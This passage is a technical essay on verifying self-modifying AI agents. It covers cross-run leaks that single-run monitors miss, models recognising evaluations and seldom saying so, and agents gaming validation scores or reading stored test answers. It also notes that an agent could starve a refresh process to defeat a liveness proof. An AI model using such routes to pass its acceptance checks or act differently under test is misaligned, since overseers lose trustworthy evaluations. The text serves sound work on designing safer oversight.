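Suppose runs a and b have the same request but different secret contents and different messages. A system with only run a meets the requirement, because it has no other run that could conflict with it, and so does a system with only run b. A test that judges each run separately and never rejects an acceptable system must therefore pass both runs. It then also passes a system that has both runs, although that system violates the requirement.

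Pandey and colleagues prove this for monitors that watch AI agents. The proof makes no assumption about how the monitor reaches its decision, so using a more capable model as the judge would not help. They also tested nine language models as judges on such a pair of runs. The models almost always approved the individual actions, but flagged the problem when given both runs together. None of the six existing guard systems the researchers surveyed compares runs.

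A test of single runs can still exclude the leak if the administrator accepts that it will also reject some harmless checks. It could require every refusal to read exactly "Access refused", or forbid the check from opening a file before granting access. The first rule would also reject a check that offers suggestions based only on the file's name. The second would reject one that reads the file only to record a checksum in a private log. Either rule seems acceptable for a permission check, since few users need its refusals to vary. Fixing the wording of a language model's answers in advance is much harder.

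### Running the system on related inputs

A requirement is a k-safety property if any violation can be shown with at most k finite runs and no further run can undo it. Keeping suspended users out is a 1-safety property because one run is enough to show a violation. The requirement on refusals is a 2-safety property. If a candidate put a different third of a password into each of three messages, and the password could be learned only from all three together, the tester would need three runs to show the leak.

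The remedy is to run the system k times and judge the k runs together. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety property of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. Combining a program with a copy of itself in this way is called self-composition. For the permission check, a test can simply call the same function twice:

```
first = refuse(user, "plan", contents="redundancies")
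second = refuse(user, "plan", contents="a summer party")
assert first == second
```

Both calls must start from the same state. Otherwise a difference could come from something else, such as an answer that the first call stored.

This test checks only the relation between the two messages, so it does not need an oracle for the right wording. Metamorphic testing means changing an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checking for that effect. The expected effect is often no change, but it can also be a change in one direction. For example, suspending a user may turn "allow" into "refuse" but never the reverse. A faulty version can satisfy such relations. A check that refuses everybody passes both of these tests, so the suite still needs ordinary input-output examples.

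A tester who constructs the pairs deliberately gets 500 of them from 1,000 runs. Searching an existing log is more expensive, because 1,000 runs contain

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

pairs, and more than 166 million groups of three. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, reduce the work by using the structure of the requirement. If all outputs have to be equal, it is enough to compare every run with the first one, which takes 999 comparisons. For refusals, the tester needs one reference run for each combination of permitted influences.

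The shortcut of comparing each run with one reference run works for equality but not for approximate agreement. Suppose refusal times may differ by at most 5 milliseconds, so that users can't learn anything from a delay. Runs of 10 and 18 milliseconds are both close enough to a reference run of 14, but they differ from each other by 8. An ordinary log may also contain hardly any useful pairs of runs, because the same user would have to request the same file before and after its contents changed.

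### Checking relations across versions

An acceptance rule can check how often such relations hold for the predecessor and for the candidate. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that does this for text classifiers. Alteron changes each labelled example by a fixed rule. Extra spaces, different capitals or a typing error should leave the classification unchanged, while inserting a "not" into a film review should reverse it. For each relation, the tool selects the examples whose original form both versions classify correctly, then measures how often each version satisfies the relation. If the candidate's rate is lower than the predecessor's by more than a set amount, Alteron reports a regression, and it can block the release if the relation is important.

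Hossain and colleagues tried ten relations on four versions of a classifier. The second version came from retraining, the third from distillation, and the fourth from quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Across these three updates, Alteron made 81 comparisons and found 16 regressions, 11 of which were serious enough to block a release. All 16 involved spaces, capitals or typing errors. Distillation caused the most regressions, and quantization caused only one.

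On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, retraining raised accuracy from 46.5% to 72.6%. But among the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share in which extra spaces made no difference fell from 69.1% to 44.7%. A rule based only on accuracy would have accepted the update despite this regression.

It is less clear that the update should have been blocked. The older version was a poor classifier, and poor classifiers can be very consistent. For example, one that gives the same answer to every input is never affected by extra spaces. A fall in consistency is a good reason to investigate, but an acceptance rule should be based on accuracy as well. The trial was also a small pilot with classifiers much simpler than the models behind current agents.

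### When some other run has to exist

Suppose the candidate picks its suggestion at random from all the public files, without reading the refused one. Two refusals will usually differ, so the candidate usually fails the test that compares two messages, although its suggestions reveal nothing about the refused file.

A weaker requirement, generalized noninterference, allows this kind of randomness. For any run, and any other contents the secret file might have had, some run with those contents must show the same message. A user who sees the message then can't rule out any contents. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022) point out in *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* that the requirement is not a k-safety property for any k, because it requires certain runs to exist instead of forbidding a combination of runs.

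Observation alone generally can't settle such a requirement. If the message suggests "holiday-dates" in one of 1,000 runs with one version of the secret file and in none of 1,000 runs with another, the tester can't call this a violation, because the next run might supply the missing match. Even if every message so far had a match, the tester couldn't declare the requirement met, because the next message might not. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, prove that no amount of observation can settle a large class of these requirements either way. Similarly, no finite run can break a promise that something will eventually happen.

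Knowing the code can settle the question. If the code draws from the same list of public files and never opens the refused one, it can produce any of its messages whatever the secret file contains. Stucki and colleagues combine observed runs with an automatic analysis of the program, but this may still give no verdict if the analysis is too imprecise.

Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, construct the runs that might supply a match instead of waiting for them to occur. For the permission check, the tester could use the code to list every message that a harmless file could produce. If a refusal contains a message that is not on the list, the check has leaked something. The list can safely include extra messages, but then finding a message on it doesn't rule out a leak, because the check might never produce that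 message for a harmless file. Beutner and Finkbeiner prove some of these requirements automatically from the code, which took a few seconds for two short programs. This kind of analysis is far from able to handle the weights of a large language model.

A self-modification can also break one of these requirements just by removing some of the predecessor's possible runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three at random. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. If a new version always outputs the secret bit, it reveals the secret, although every one of its runs was also a possible run of the old version. A comparison that checks only for behaviour the predecessor could never have shown would accept the new version. Removing runs can't break a k-safety property, because it never creates a forbidden combination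 of runs.

### Why random outputs call for frequencies

The old version of that system leaks too. If it chooses each of its three options equally often, it outputs 1 in two thirds of runs when the secret bit is 1 and in one third when the bit is 0. An observer who can repeat the run will soon work out the secret. Each output must therefore be equally likely in both cases, not just possible.

The same applies to language models, because their answers are partly random. Requiring identical answers from two runs would fail a model for variation unrelated to the secret, while checking only whether an answer was possible would let nearly anything pass. The tester instead has to run each of the related inputs many times and compare how often each answer appears, as when comparing two versions of a model. Pandey and colleagues prove that a single run can't settle whether these frequencies depend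 on the secret, and that even many runs provide only statistical evidence.

Detecting small differences takes many runs. Suppose an agent suggests a certain file in 10% of refusals with one version of the secret file and in 12% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 3,800 runs with each version.

### Opinions and names

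Testing for sycophancy means comparing runs, because a model that agrees with its user may simply think the user is right. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) therefore defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user stating a belief. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) adds that a model can reasonably change its answer in response to new evidence, so the two prompts being compared should contain the same facts and arguments and differ only in the user's stated opinion.

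In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three Chinese models 12,165 yes-or-no questions, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the answer is Yes". They also allowed the answer "uncertain" and tested each model with its reasoning on and off, which made six set-ups. When the stated belief was wrong, accuracy fell in five of the six, by at most 5.2 points.

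The matched answers show much larger effects. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 12.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones and another 18.4% to "uncertain". Its overall accuracy fell far less than these losses suggest, presumably because other answers became correct. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since the researchers ran most prompts only once.

They also tried instructing the models to judge the facts independently. This raised Qwen-Plus's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but did not improve the accuracy of the other two models. In some set-ups the models agreed less often with false beliefs but also changed correct answers to "uncertain". An agent that added such an instruction to its own prompt could therefore score better on a sycophancy test while becoming less useful.

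Another kind of pair, used to test decisions about people, differs only in an irrelevant attribute. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills. Each model estimated salaries in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

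The versions differed in names, titles and pronouns, and in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When Keita and colleagues made the descriptions identical, three out of four models still gave higher estimates for the male name, title and pronouns when acting as a recruiter, but only one did when acting as a senior expert. Much of the original difference came from the descriptions. To find out what causes a change, a tester has to vary one thing at a time.

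Averages can hide changes in individual decisions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a telephone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles for each model. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, while the newer ones either favoured Black names or showed no significant difference.

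GPT-5.4-mini was one of the models with no significant difference, at 0.14 points. Yet its decision changed with the name in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%. Only the applicant with the White name got an interview in 871 of these pairs, and only the applicant with the Black name did in the other 904. The model therefore nearly meets a requirement of equal interview rates for the two groups, but in all 1,775 pairs it violates a requirement to treat applicants the same when they differ only in name. An acceptance rule has to specify which requirement applies.

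Some of those changes may not be due to the names. Gao and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable word every time, but identical requests can still produce different answers. Keita and colleagues therefore repeated some prompts unchanged to see how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Without such a baseline, the 1,775 pairs are an upper limit on the effect of the names.

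### When a model recognises a test

Tests are informative only if the system behaves the same way in real use. This requirement is also a form of noninterference, where the secret is whether a test is under way. It is harder to check than the other relations, because a tester can change the signs of a test, such as a user called "test_user_1", but can't directly set what the model believes. The tester also has no run for comparison in which the model believes the situation is real.

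Models often recognise tests. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Searching the model's output for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases.

The evidence on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is mixed. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* cites results in which Claude behaved better when it remarked that it was in a test. In the paper's own experiments, Gemini acted unethically less often when it took an artificial scenario for a safety test or a trap, but more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a role-play. The team notes that this correlation does not prove that the belief caused the behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument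 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that a reasoning model's behaviour changes little when it says it is being tested. A tester therefore can't assume that a model will behave worse in real use than in tests, or correct for the difference by a fixed amount.

A more promising approach is to make the test resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a candidate model write the next reply. The models treated these conversations as tests about as rarely as they did real ones, and far less often than ordinary evaluations. Over several releases, the frequency of some kind of forbidden content changed substantially from one model to the next in 13 cases. The method correctly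 predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven.

The method was less reliable at estimating how often a behaviour would occur. For GPT-5.4, one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common in real use as the method had predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that did not behave as they do in ChatGPT.

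The administrator could use the same method by replaying real requests to the agent in a copy of the file system. The tester would still have to insert rare events, such as a change to a secret file, but the agent would have fewer signs that it is in a test if everything else came from real use.

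## Testing promises that something will eventually happen

Suppose the administrator relaxes the policy on suspensions so that the agent may store its answers, provided that a withdrawn permission eventually stops working. The candidate that never refreshes its stored answers breaks this promise, but no test can prove it, because however often the candidate lets a suspended user in, it might still refuse the next request.

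### Safety and liveness

A trace property, which each run meets or breaks on its own, is a safety property if it requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property if it requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this precise. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state for ever. For a property P, the definitions are

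safety: every run that breaks P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P

liveness: every finite run has a continuation that satisfies P

"Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because a missing answer may still come. It differs from a safety property such as "suspended users never get in", which is permanently violated once a suspended user gets in. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, list 30 requirements for systems of AI agents, including a liveness requirement like this one. Prohibitions are usually simpler than such requirements. *Agentproof* (2026) examined 15 practical safety policies for agents, and all of them were safety properties in this technical sense.

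Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "each request gets the right answer" combines "no request gets a wrong answer" with "each request eventually gets an answer". A permission check that hangs on every request satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property.

The proof constructs both parts from P. The safety part contains every run whose finite beginnings can each be extended to a run that satisfies P. The liveness part contains the runs that satisfy P and all runs outside the safety part. A run in both parts must therefore satisfy P. The second part is a liveness property because every finite run has a continuation in it. If some continuation satisfies P, that continuation is in the liveness part. If none does, every continuation is outside the safety part and so in the liveness part.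 *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a different proof of the theorem, checked by computer.

### Why the test cannot fail

The administrator's promise means that, from some point after each withdrawal, the check refuses every request that depended on the permission, unless someone restores it. Suppose a tester suspends a user who then requests the file 1,000 times, and the candidate grants every request. If the check then refused request 1,001 and all later ones, the longer run would keep the promise. The candidate's code would never do this, but a tester who sees only the first 1,000 results can't know that.

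The test can't confirm the promise either, because a check that has refused 1,000 requests may allow the next one. Amjad and colleagues study a logic that gives a verdict of true or false when a finite run settles the question, and no verdict otherwise. "This request eventually gets an answer" becomes true when the answer arrives, but the promise about withdrawn permissions never gets a verdict. A tester who gives up after an hour and records a failure has tested a different promise, one with a one-hour time limit.

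### What a time limit changes

"A withdrawn permission stops working within five seconds" is a safety property. If a suspended user gets in six seconds after the suspension, the property has been violated, and refusing later requests doesn't change that. A test of this property can fail only if it includes a request made after the five seconds are up. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) explains that a response within a time limit behaves much like a safety property because time always moves on.

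A guard can also enforce a limit. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that programs that monitor another program as it runs can enforce safety properties. For the permission check, a guard outside the agent's control could delete each stored answer five seconds after the look-up. As long as the agent can't keep answers anywhere else, no edit to its code could make a withdrawn permission last longer.

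However, the limit rejects some versions that keep the original promise. A check that refreshes its store every ten seconds fails, even if the administrator would have accepted ten seconds. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi point out in *From Liveness to Promptness* that the right limit often depends on the system and may change when the system does, which is a problem for an agent that keeps changing itself. Still, they observe that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean within some limit, even if they don't know what it is.

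A time limit can also reward updates that make a system less capable. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a series of updates in which the score under a time limit rises at every step while the true score falls. Suppose the starting version solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to count, so it scores 0. Each update speeds up one task enough to count, but the system can no longer solve one of the slow ones. After five updates it scores 5 but can solve only five tasks. No deception is involved. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost tasks.

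A passed test also doesn't show how quickly later withdrawals will take effect. A check might save time by doubling the interval between refreshes. It refreshes its store one second after starting, again two seconds later, then four seconds after that. Any withdrawal in the first seven seconds takes effect within four seconds, and the check passes. The twelfth refresh comes 4,095 seconds after the start, and the next one 4,096 seconds later. A permission withdrawn just after the twelfth refresh can therefore keep working for more than an hour.

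Under the doubling check, every withdrawal eventually takes effect, but no single limit covers all withdrawals. Kupferman and colleagues devised a logic that can require some limit to exist without specifying it. Tests can't show that a system violates this requirement, because a larger limit might always fit the results. For systems with finitely many states, however, software can check the requirement from a description of the system, with about the same worst-case computation as for an ordinary "eventually".

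### Proving progress

Such analysis uses the code or a model of it, not recorded runs. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety rest on an invariant, a condition that every step preserves. Proofs of liveness instead use a progress measure, or ranking function, that can't fall forever. It is typically a whole number that falls at each step and can't drop below zero.

Suppose a new version of the permission check goes through its stored answers in order, looking up one again at each step. If the administrator withdraws a permission whose stored answer is 300th in line, the measure starts at 300 and falls by one at each step, so the old answer is gone within 300 steps. New answers have to join the back of the line, because otherwise they could keep the old one waiting forever. Requiring the measure to fall at every step is stricter than the original promise, but a test can show a violation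 by finding a single step where the measure doesn't fall. A proof that the measure falls at every possible step also proves the original promise, provided the check keeps taking steps.

Finding a measure can take some ingenuity. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give this example:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

If x starts at 5 and y at −2, x takes the values 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2. Because x rises before it falls, it can't serve alone as a measure that falls at every step. Li and colleagues use two measures in turn. The first, −y, falls until y is positive, and from then on the second, x, falls.

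Their tool has a language model propose the measures and a separate program verify them. It proved that 333 of 358 test programs always finish. The verifier also checks that the model hasn't altered the original program, since the model might otherwise prove that an easier program finishes. The tool only handles programs with a single loop, which are much simpler than a whole agent. But an acceptance rule could divide the work in the same way. The agent would supply a measure alongside its change, and a checker that the agent can't edit would verify the measure.

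The 300 steps are no use if the part that refreshes the store never gets to run. Proofs of liveness therefore often need a fairness assumption, for example that any part of the system that stays ready to run eventually runs. This assumption is itself a liveness property, so tests can't refute it. An agent could make it false, without making the proof invalid, by editing something else. For example, it could give the refreshing part the lowest priority on a machine that is never idle. The administrator should write the assumption down and keep the scheduling settings off the list of parts that the agent may edit.

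A model checker can explore every state of a small component. A model of the permission check with one user and one file needs only six states, because the permission is either in force or withdrawn and the stored answer is "allow", "refuse" or missing. The candidate that never refreshes its store accepts a request when the permission is withdrawn but "allow" is still stored, and its state stays the same afterwards. The model checker finds this loop, which the system can repeat for ever, and this proves that the candidate breaks the promise. Testing could only show more repetitions of the loop. The proof applies to the model, so someone has to make sure that the model still matches the code after every change.

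### Promises about later versions

The administrator may also want to know that every later version will still accept correction, for instance by letting people undo a change. This is a safety property of the sequence of versions, although it resembles a liveness property because it concerns an endless future. If version 40 refuses a correction, the claim is false whatever later versions do. Tests on the versions built so far can refute the claim but never establish it, because the next version may refuse a correction. "Every known fault is eventually corrected in some later version" is a liveness property, and no finite number of versions can refute it.

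The tests need a time limit even to refute the claim that the agent accepts correction. If accepting a correction means only that the agent eventually obeys, a version that has ignored the administrator for a day hasn't yet failed. A test can detect a failure if the agent is instead required to undo the change within a minute.

Establishing the claim requires an argument by induction, showing that the current version accepts correction and that every change the acceptance rule allows preserves this property. The rule would have to determine what each candidate can do in any situation, which an automatic procedure can do only to a limited extent.

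### What Rice's theorem implies

A theorem published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 covers properties that some programs have and others lack, and that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its text is written. For any such property, no procedure that always finishes can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has it.

This is because such a procedure could solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can do this. For example, a permission check could first run an unrelated program and let everyone in once that program finishes. An acceptance rule that could always determine whether a check ever admits a suspended user could also determine whether the unrelated program finishes.

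Moser and colleagues apply similar reasoning to self-modification. They construct a candidate that runs the acceptance rule on itself and is an improvement exactly when the rule rejects it, so the rule misjudges it either way. Hiding the rule makes this candidate harder to write, but doesn't make the rule correct on every candidate. Adding randomness doesn't remove the limit either.

The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from judging a particular candidate. For example, a check whose only instruction is "refuse" plainly never lets a suspended user in. An acceptance rule can also avoid all false acceptances by requiring a proof, as the Gödel machine does. According to Moser and colleagues, such a rule misses infinitely many real improvements, but the administrator may not need those. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that consult a person, though a person can also be wrong.

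*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws the much stronger conclusion that no algorithm can certify the safety of a truly general system that modifies itself. Rice's theorem alone doesn't support this, because it rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs but still allows proofs about individual programs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) is more accurate in treating such results as limits on self-improvement that don't rule it out.

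### The finite-rulebook theorem

A recent theorem separates what evidence can confirm from what it can't. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks whether two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, could together sort every program correctly. There are three assumptions:

- Programs are deterministic and can express any computation, including running other programs and referring to their own code, with no fixed limit on time or memory.
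- The requirement divides programs into permitted and forbidden ones only by what an observer can see them do.
- Each rulebook is finite, and every program it covers has a finite certificate that a procedure can check in finite time. The certificate may be of any length.

Pérez-Acle calls a set of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually confirms every program in the set and never confirms one outside it. The procedure may run for ever on a program outside the set. The theorem gives these answers for three requirements:

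| Requirement | Are the violating programs confirmable? | Are the complying programs confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every input | No | No |

Therefore, no pair of such rulebooks is exact for any of the three requirements. The top row shows the familiar asymmetry of safety, where running a program can reveal a violation but never rule one out.

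The bottom row is the liveness requirement that a program eventually answer every input, and two constructions explain it. The first program takes a number n and runs an unrelated program for n steps. If the unrelated program has finished by then, the first program loops for ever, and otherwise it answers, so it answers every input exactly when the unrelated program never finishes. The second program runs the unrelated program to the end before it answers anything, so it violates the requirement exactly when the unrelated program never finishes. Confirming every case of compliance, or every violation, would therefore require confirming that programs run for ever, and no procedure can do that for every such program.

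A time limit makes all three requirements decidable, but a checker that is always right must run for roughly the whole limit on some programs. Such programs may be rare in practice. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and running them for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones whose status was known. But every checker that stopped before the limit failed on programs written to defeat it. An agent that searches for changes its acceptance rule will pass probably falls somewhere between these two cases, so the results for random programs offer little reassurance about it.

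### Whether restricting the edits escapes the theorem

Restricting the allowed edits avoids the theorem if the remaining programs can no longer express every computation. Suppose the agent may decide only whether each of the four look-ups in the permission check runs in parallel. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 versions, and someone can verify all of them in advance. Pérez-Acle proves that an acceptance rule needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must accept and no forbidden ones. The list may leave out other good programs. The Linux kernel uses this approach for small extension programs, accepting only those it can prove safe and rejecting some harmless ones.

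The acceptance rule has to check that the resulting version is on the list. Limiting where the agent may edit is not enough, because if it can write any code inside a single look-up, that look-up can start by running an unrelated program, and the theorem applies again. Limiting the size of each edit is not enough either, because an agent that may add one instruction at a time can eventually build any program.

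Real computers have finite memory, so every question about them is decidable in principle. But a program with m bits of memory can take up to about 2ᵐ steps before it repeats a state. With only 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ steps.

A restriction can also establish the claim about later versions. If a separate program undoes changes, and the agent can neither edit nor block it, every permitted change leaves that program working, so people can undo a change to any later version. The argument doesn't cover other kinds of correction, such as getting a later version to follow a new instruction from the administrator.

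## How many examples are enough when the system searches for changes

If the agent may write any code in its permission check, the administrator can't verify every version in advance and has to rely mostly on tests. The number of tests needed depends on how many versions the agent could try and what information it has about the tests.

### One candidate, or several hundred

Suppose the agent writes a single candidate before anyone draws the tests, and the tests are a random sample of the requests the check will receive in use. A candidate that fails on a share p of requests has a (1 − p)ᵐ chance of passing all m tests, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/m. If the candidate passes all of 100 tests, the administrator can therefore be 95% confident that it fails on at most about 3% of requests. With 300 tests, that limit falls to about 1%.

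This no longer holds if the agent tries many candidates and keeps whichever passes. A candidate that fails on 5% of requests has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tests:

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0059

But if the agent tries 500 candidates of this kind, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0059)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

With 180 tests, this chance falls below 5%. Independence isn't essential here, because the sum of the 500 separate chances is already only 4.9%.

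This is a blind search, in which nothing about the tests influences the candidates. Guarding against it takes only about 14 more tests each time the number of candidates doubles, so a million candidates would need 328 tests in total.

A search can use some examples to propose candidates and hold back the rest to choose among them. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose programs after seeing one part of a set of examples, then picked the program with the fewest errors on the held-out part. With 200 examples in total, the method often recovered the exact rule on tasks such as recognising prime numbers.

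### A search that sees the tests

An agent that can read the tests can write a candidate specifically to pass them, so asking how likely that candidate was to pass is pointless. Instead, we count every candidate the agent could have submitted for any possible set of tests. Let H be the set of these candidates and |H| its size, and call a candidate bad if it fails on more than a fraction ε of requests.

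A given bad candidate passes m random tests with a chance of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any bad candidate in H passes is therefore less than |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough that

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many tests, there is probably no bad candidate in H that passes, so it doesn't matter how cleverly the agent chooses among them. For an error of 1% and 95% confidence, the formula gives these numbers:

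| Candidates the agent could submit | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 300 |
| Any of the 65,536 rules for four yes-or-no facts | 1,400 |
| Any edit of 100 bits (about 12 characters) | 7,200 |
| Any edit of 1,000 bits (125 characters) | 69,600 |
| Any text as long as the five-line permission check (177 characters) | 98,400 |

These numbers apply to a rule that demands a perfect result. A rule that tolerates some failures needs far more tests, because it has to estimate how often each candidate fails. Estimating the failure rate of every 100-bit edit to within one percentage point takes about 365,000 tests, by a bound that Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) use in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*.

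### Why short edits can't memorise much

Limiting an edit's length works because stored answers take up space. If the right answer to each of 200 tests were an unpredictable yes or no, any one edit would match all of them with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰ edits of 100 bits, so the probability that at least one matches is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A 100-bit edit that passes 7,200 tests has almost certainly captured some regularity that also holds for other requests.

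The argument fails if the candidate can read the answers when it runs. The line "return answers[request]" has 23 characters and passes any number of tests if it can read the file of correct answers. The first step of the derivation assumed that a bad candidate passes each new test with a probability of at most 1 − ε, but this one always passes. The bound still holds if the agent reads the answers while it writes the edit, as long as the finished edit can't look them up. The tester therefore has to keep the answers away from the running candidate, including any copy in the weights of a language model that the candidate calls.

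Bertran and colleagues tested the link between short descriptions and genuine gains. They had Claude-based agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets, guided by scores on a validation set they could not open. A second agent then summarised each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and a third rebuilt the model from that summary and the training data. The rebuilt model matched the original to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases.

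The researchers next gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the model scored more than 10% better on the validation data than on data the agents had never seen. These false gains disappeared when another agent rebuilt the models from 128-token summaries. Treating a failed rebuild as a sign of a false gain caught all 38 cases and wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

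This is useful evidence, though the mathematical guarantee behind it is weak. With 5,000 validation examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token summary allows a gap of about 20 percentage points. A successful rebuild also doesn't show that a change is safe, because a change can be faulty without memorising any test answers. For example, any programmer could rebuild the agent's faulty permission check from the short summary "Save each answer under the user and the file".

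Small edits also add up, since ten successive edits of 100 bits can lead to as many versions as one edit of 1,000 bits. An administrator who wants to rely on the same tests throughout therefore needs 69,600 tests. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove a general result of this kind. A system that modifies itself keeps the usual guarantees of learning from a sample only if the set of all versions it could reach has limited capacity, which roughly means limited variety of behaviour. They propose accepting a modification only if it achieves a minimum gain on validation data and keeps capacity under a cap that depends on the amount of data.

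### Counting the programs that still fit

In programming by example, a synthesiser can reduce the number of tests by first shrinking H. *SynGuar* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that requests examples one at a time and, after each one, calculates an upper limit on how many programs still fit. Once further examples no longer seem worthwhile, the tool puts the latest limit into the formula and requests a final batch.

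One of their tasks is to put commas between the first four words of a text. After one example, about 10⁴² programs still fitted, and the formula would have required 2,018 more examples. After twelve, only 18 programs were left. For an error of 5% and 98% confidence, the final batch then had to exceed

(ln 18 + ln 50) / 0.05 ≈ 136

so 149 examples were enough in total. The final batch must be new, because the first twelve examples determined which 18 programs were left.

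Across 16 text-processing tasks, SynGuar needed 197 examples on average and found exactly the right program in 94% of runs. With four random examples, the same synthesiser found it in 34% of runs. On 59 other tasks, a second synthesiser needed 357 examples on average and was right in 90% of runs, compared with 68% when given four examples. The inputs were randomly generated strings, so the guarantee covers similar strings but not necessarily the ones people type.

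This way of counting doesn't work for the Python programs that fit a set of tests. For an agent that edits its own code, the administrator has to use a limit on length instead, which gives a much larger H.

### Examples that a teacher chooses

Random tests are an inefficient way to single out a program. The teaching dimension of a language is the smallest number of examples that is always enough to identify a program in it, if someone who knows the right program chooses them well. The eight earlier rules of the form "not suspended, and at least one of these facts is true" have a teaching dimension of three. To teach the actual policy, the administrator shows three unsuspended users who may open a file: one who only owns it, one who only belongs to its group, and one who has access only because it is public. The formula for random tests gives about 500 examples for the same rules at 1% error.

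For all 65,536 rules, the teaching dimension is 16, because leaving out any input leaves two rules that fit.

Such small numbers are enough only if the learner keeps to programs in the agreed language. An agent writing ordinary code can satisfy the three examples with a function that lets everyone in. Chosen examples also can't be used to estimate how often a candidate fails in use, because they aren't a random sample. But they can expose faults that a random sample would almost always miss, such as the stored answers, so a suite should contain both chosen and random examples.

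### Using the same tests again

Few administrators can produce thousands of new tests for each candidate change, so they reuse the old ones. The agent then learns something about the tests from each result, even if it never sees the tests themselves.

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied how many questions can be answered accurately from one sample when each question may depend on earlier answers. If all the questions are fixed in advance, the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions. If the questions are adaptive and the answers are exact averages, the sample has to grow in proportion to the number of questions, because the answers can reveal nearly the whole sample and the questioner can then ask something for which that sample is misleading. For a sample of size n, adding a little random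 noise to each answer raises the number of questions that can be answered accurately from roughly n to roughly n².

Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* how easily someone can exploit exact scores. In the machine-learning competitions they study, participants submit predicted labels for test data and see a score on a public leaderboard. An attacker can submit many sets of random yes-or-no labels, keep those that score at least 50%, and take a majority vote among them for each label. After k submissions on n labels, this inflates the score by an amount on the order of √(k/n). By a rough calculation, 2,000 random submissions on 4,000 labels would give a score of about 65%, but the attacker would still get only 50% on other data.

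Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Each success makes the next one harder, so random submissions soon yield no new information. The largest error is then on the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with k.

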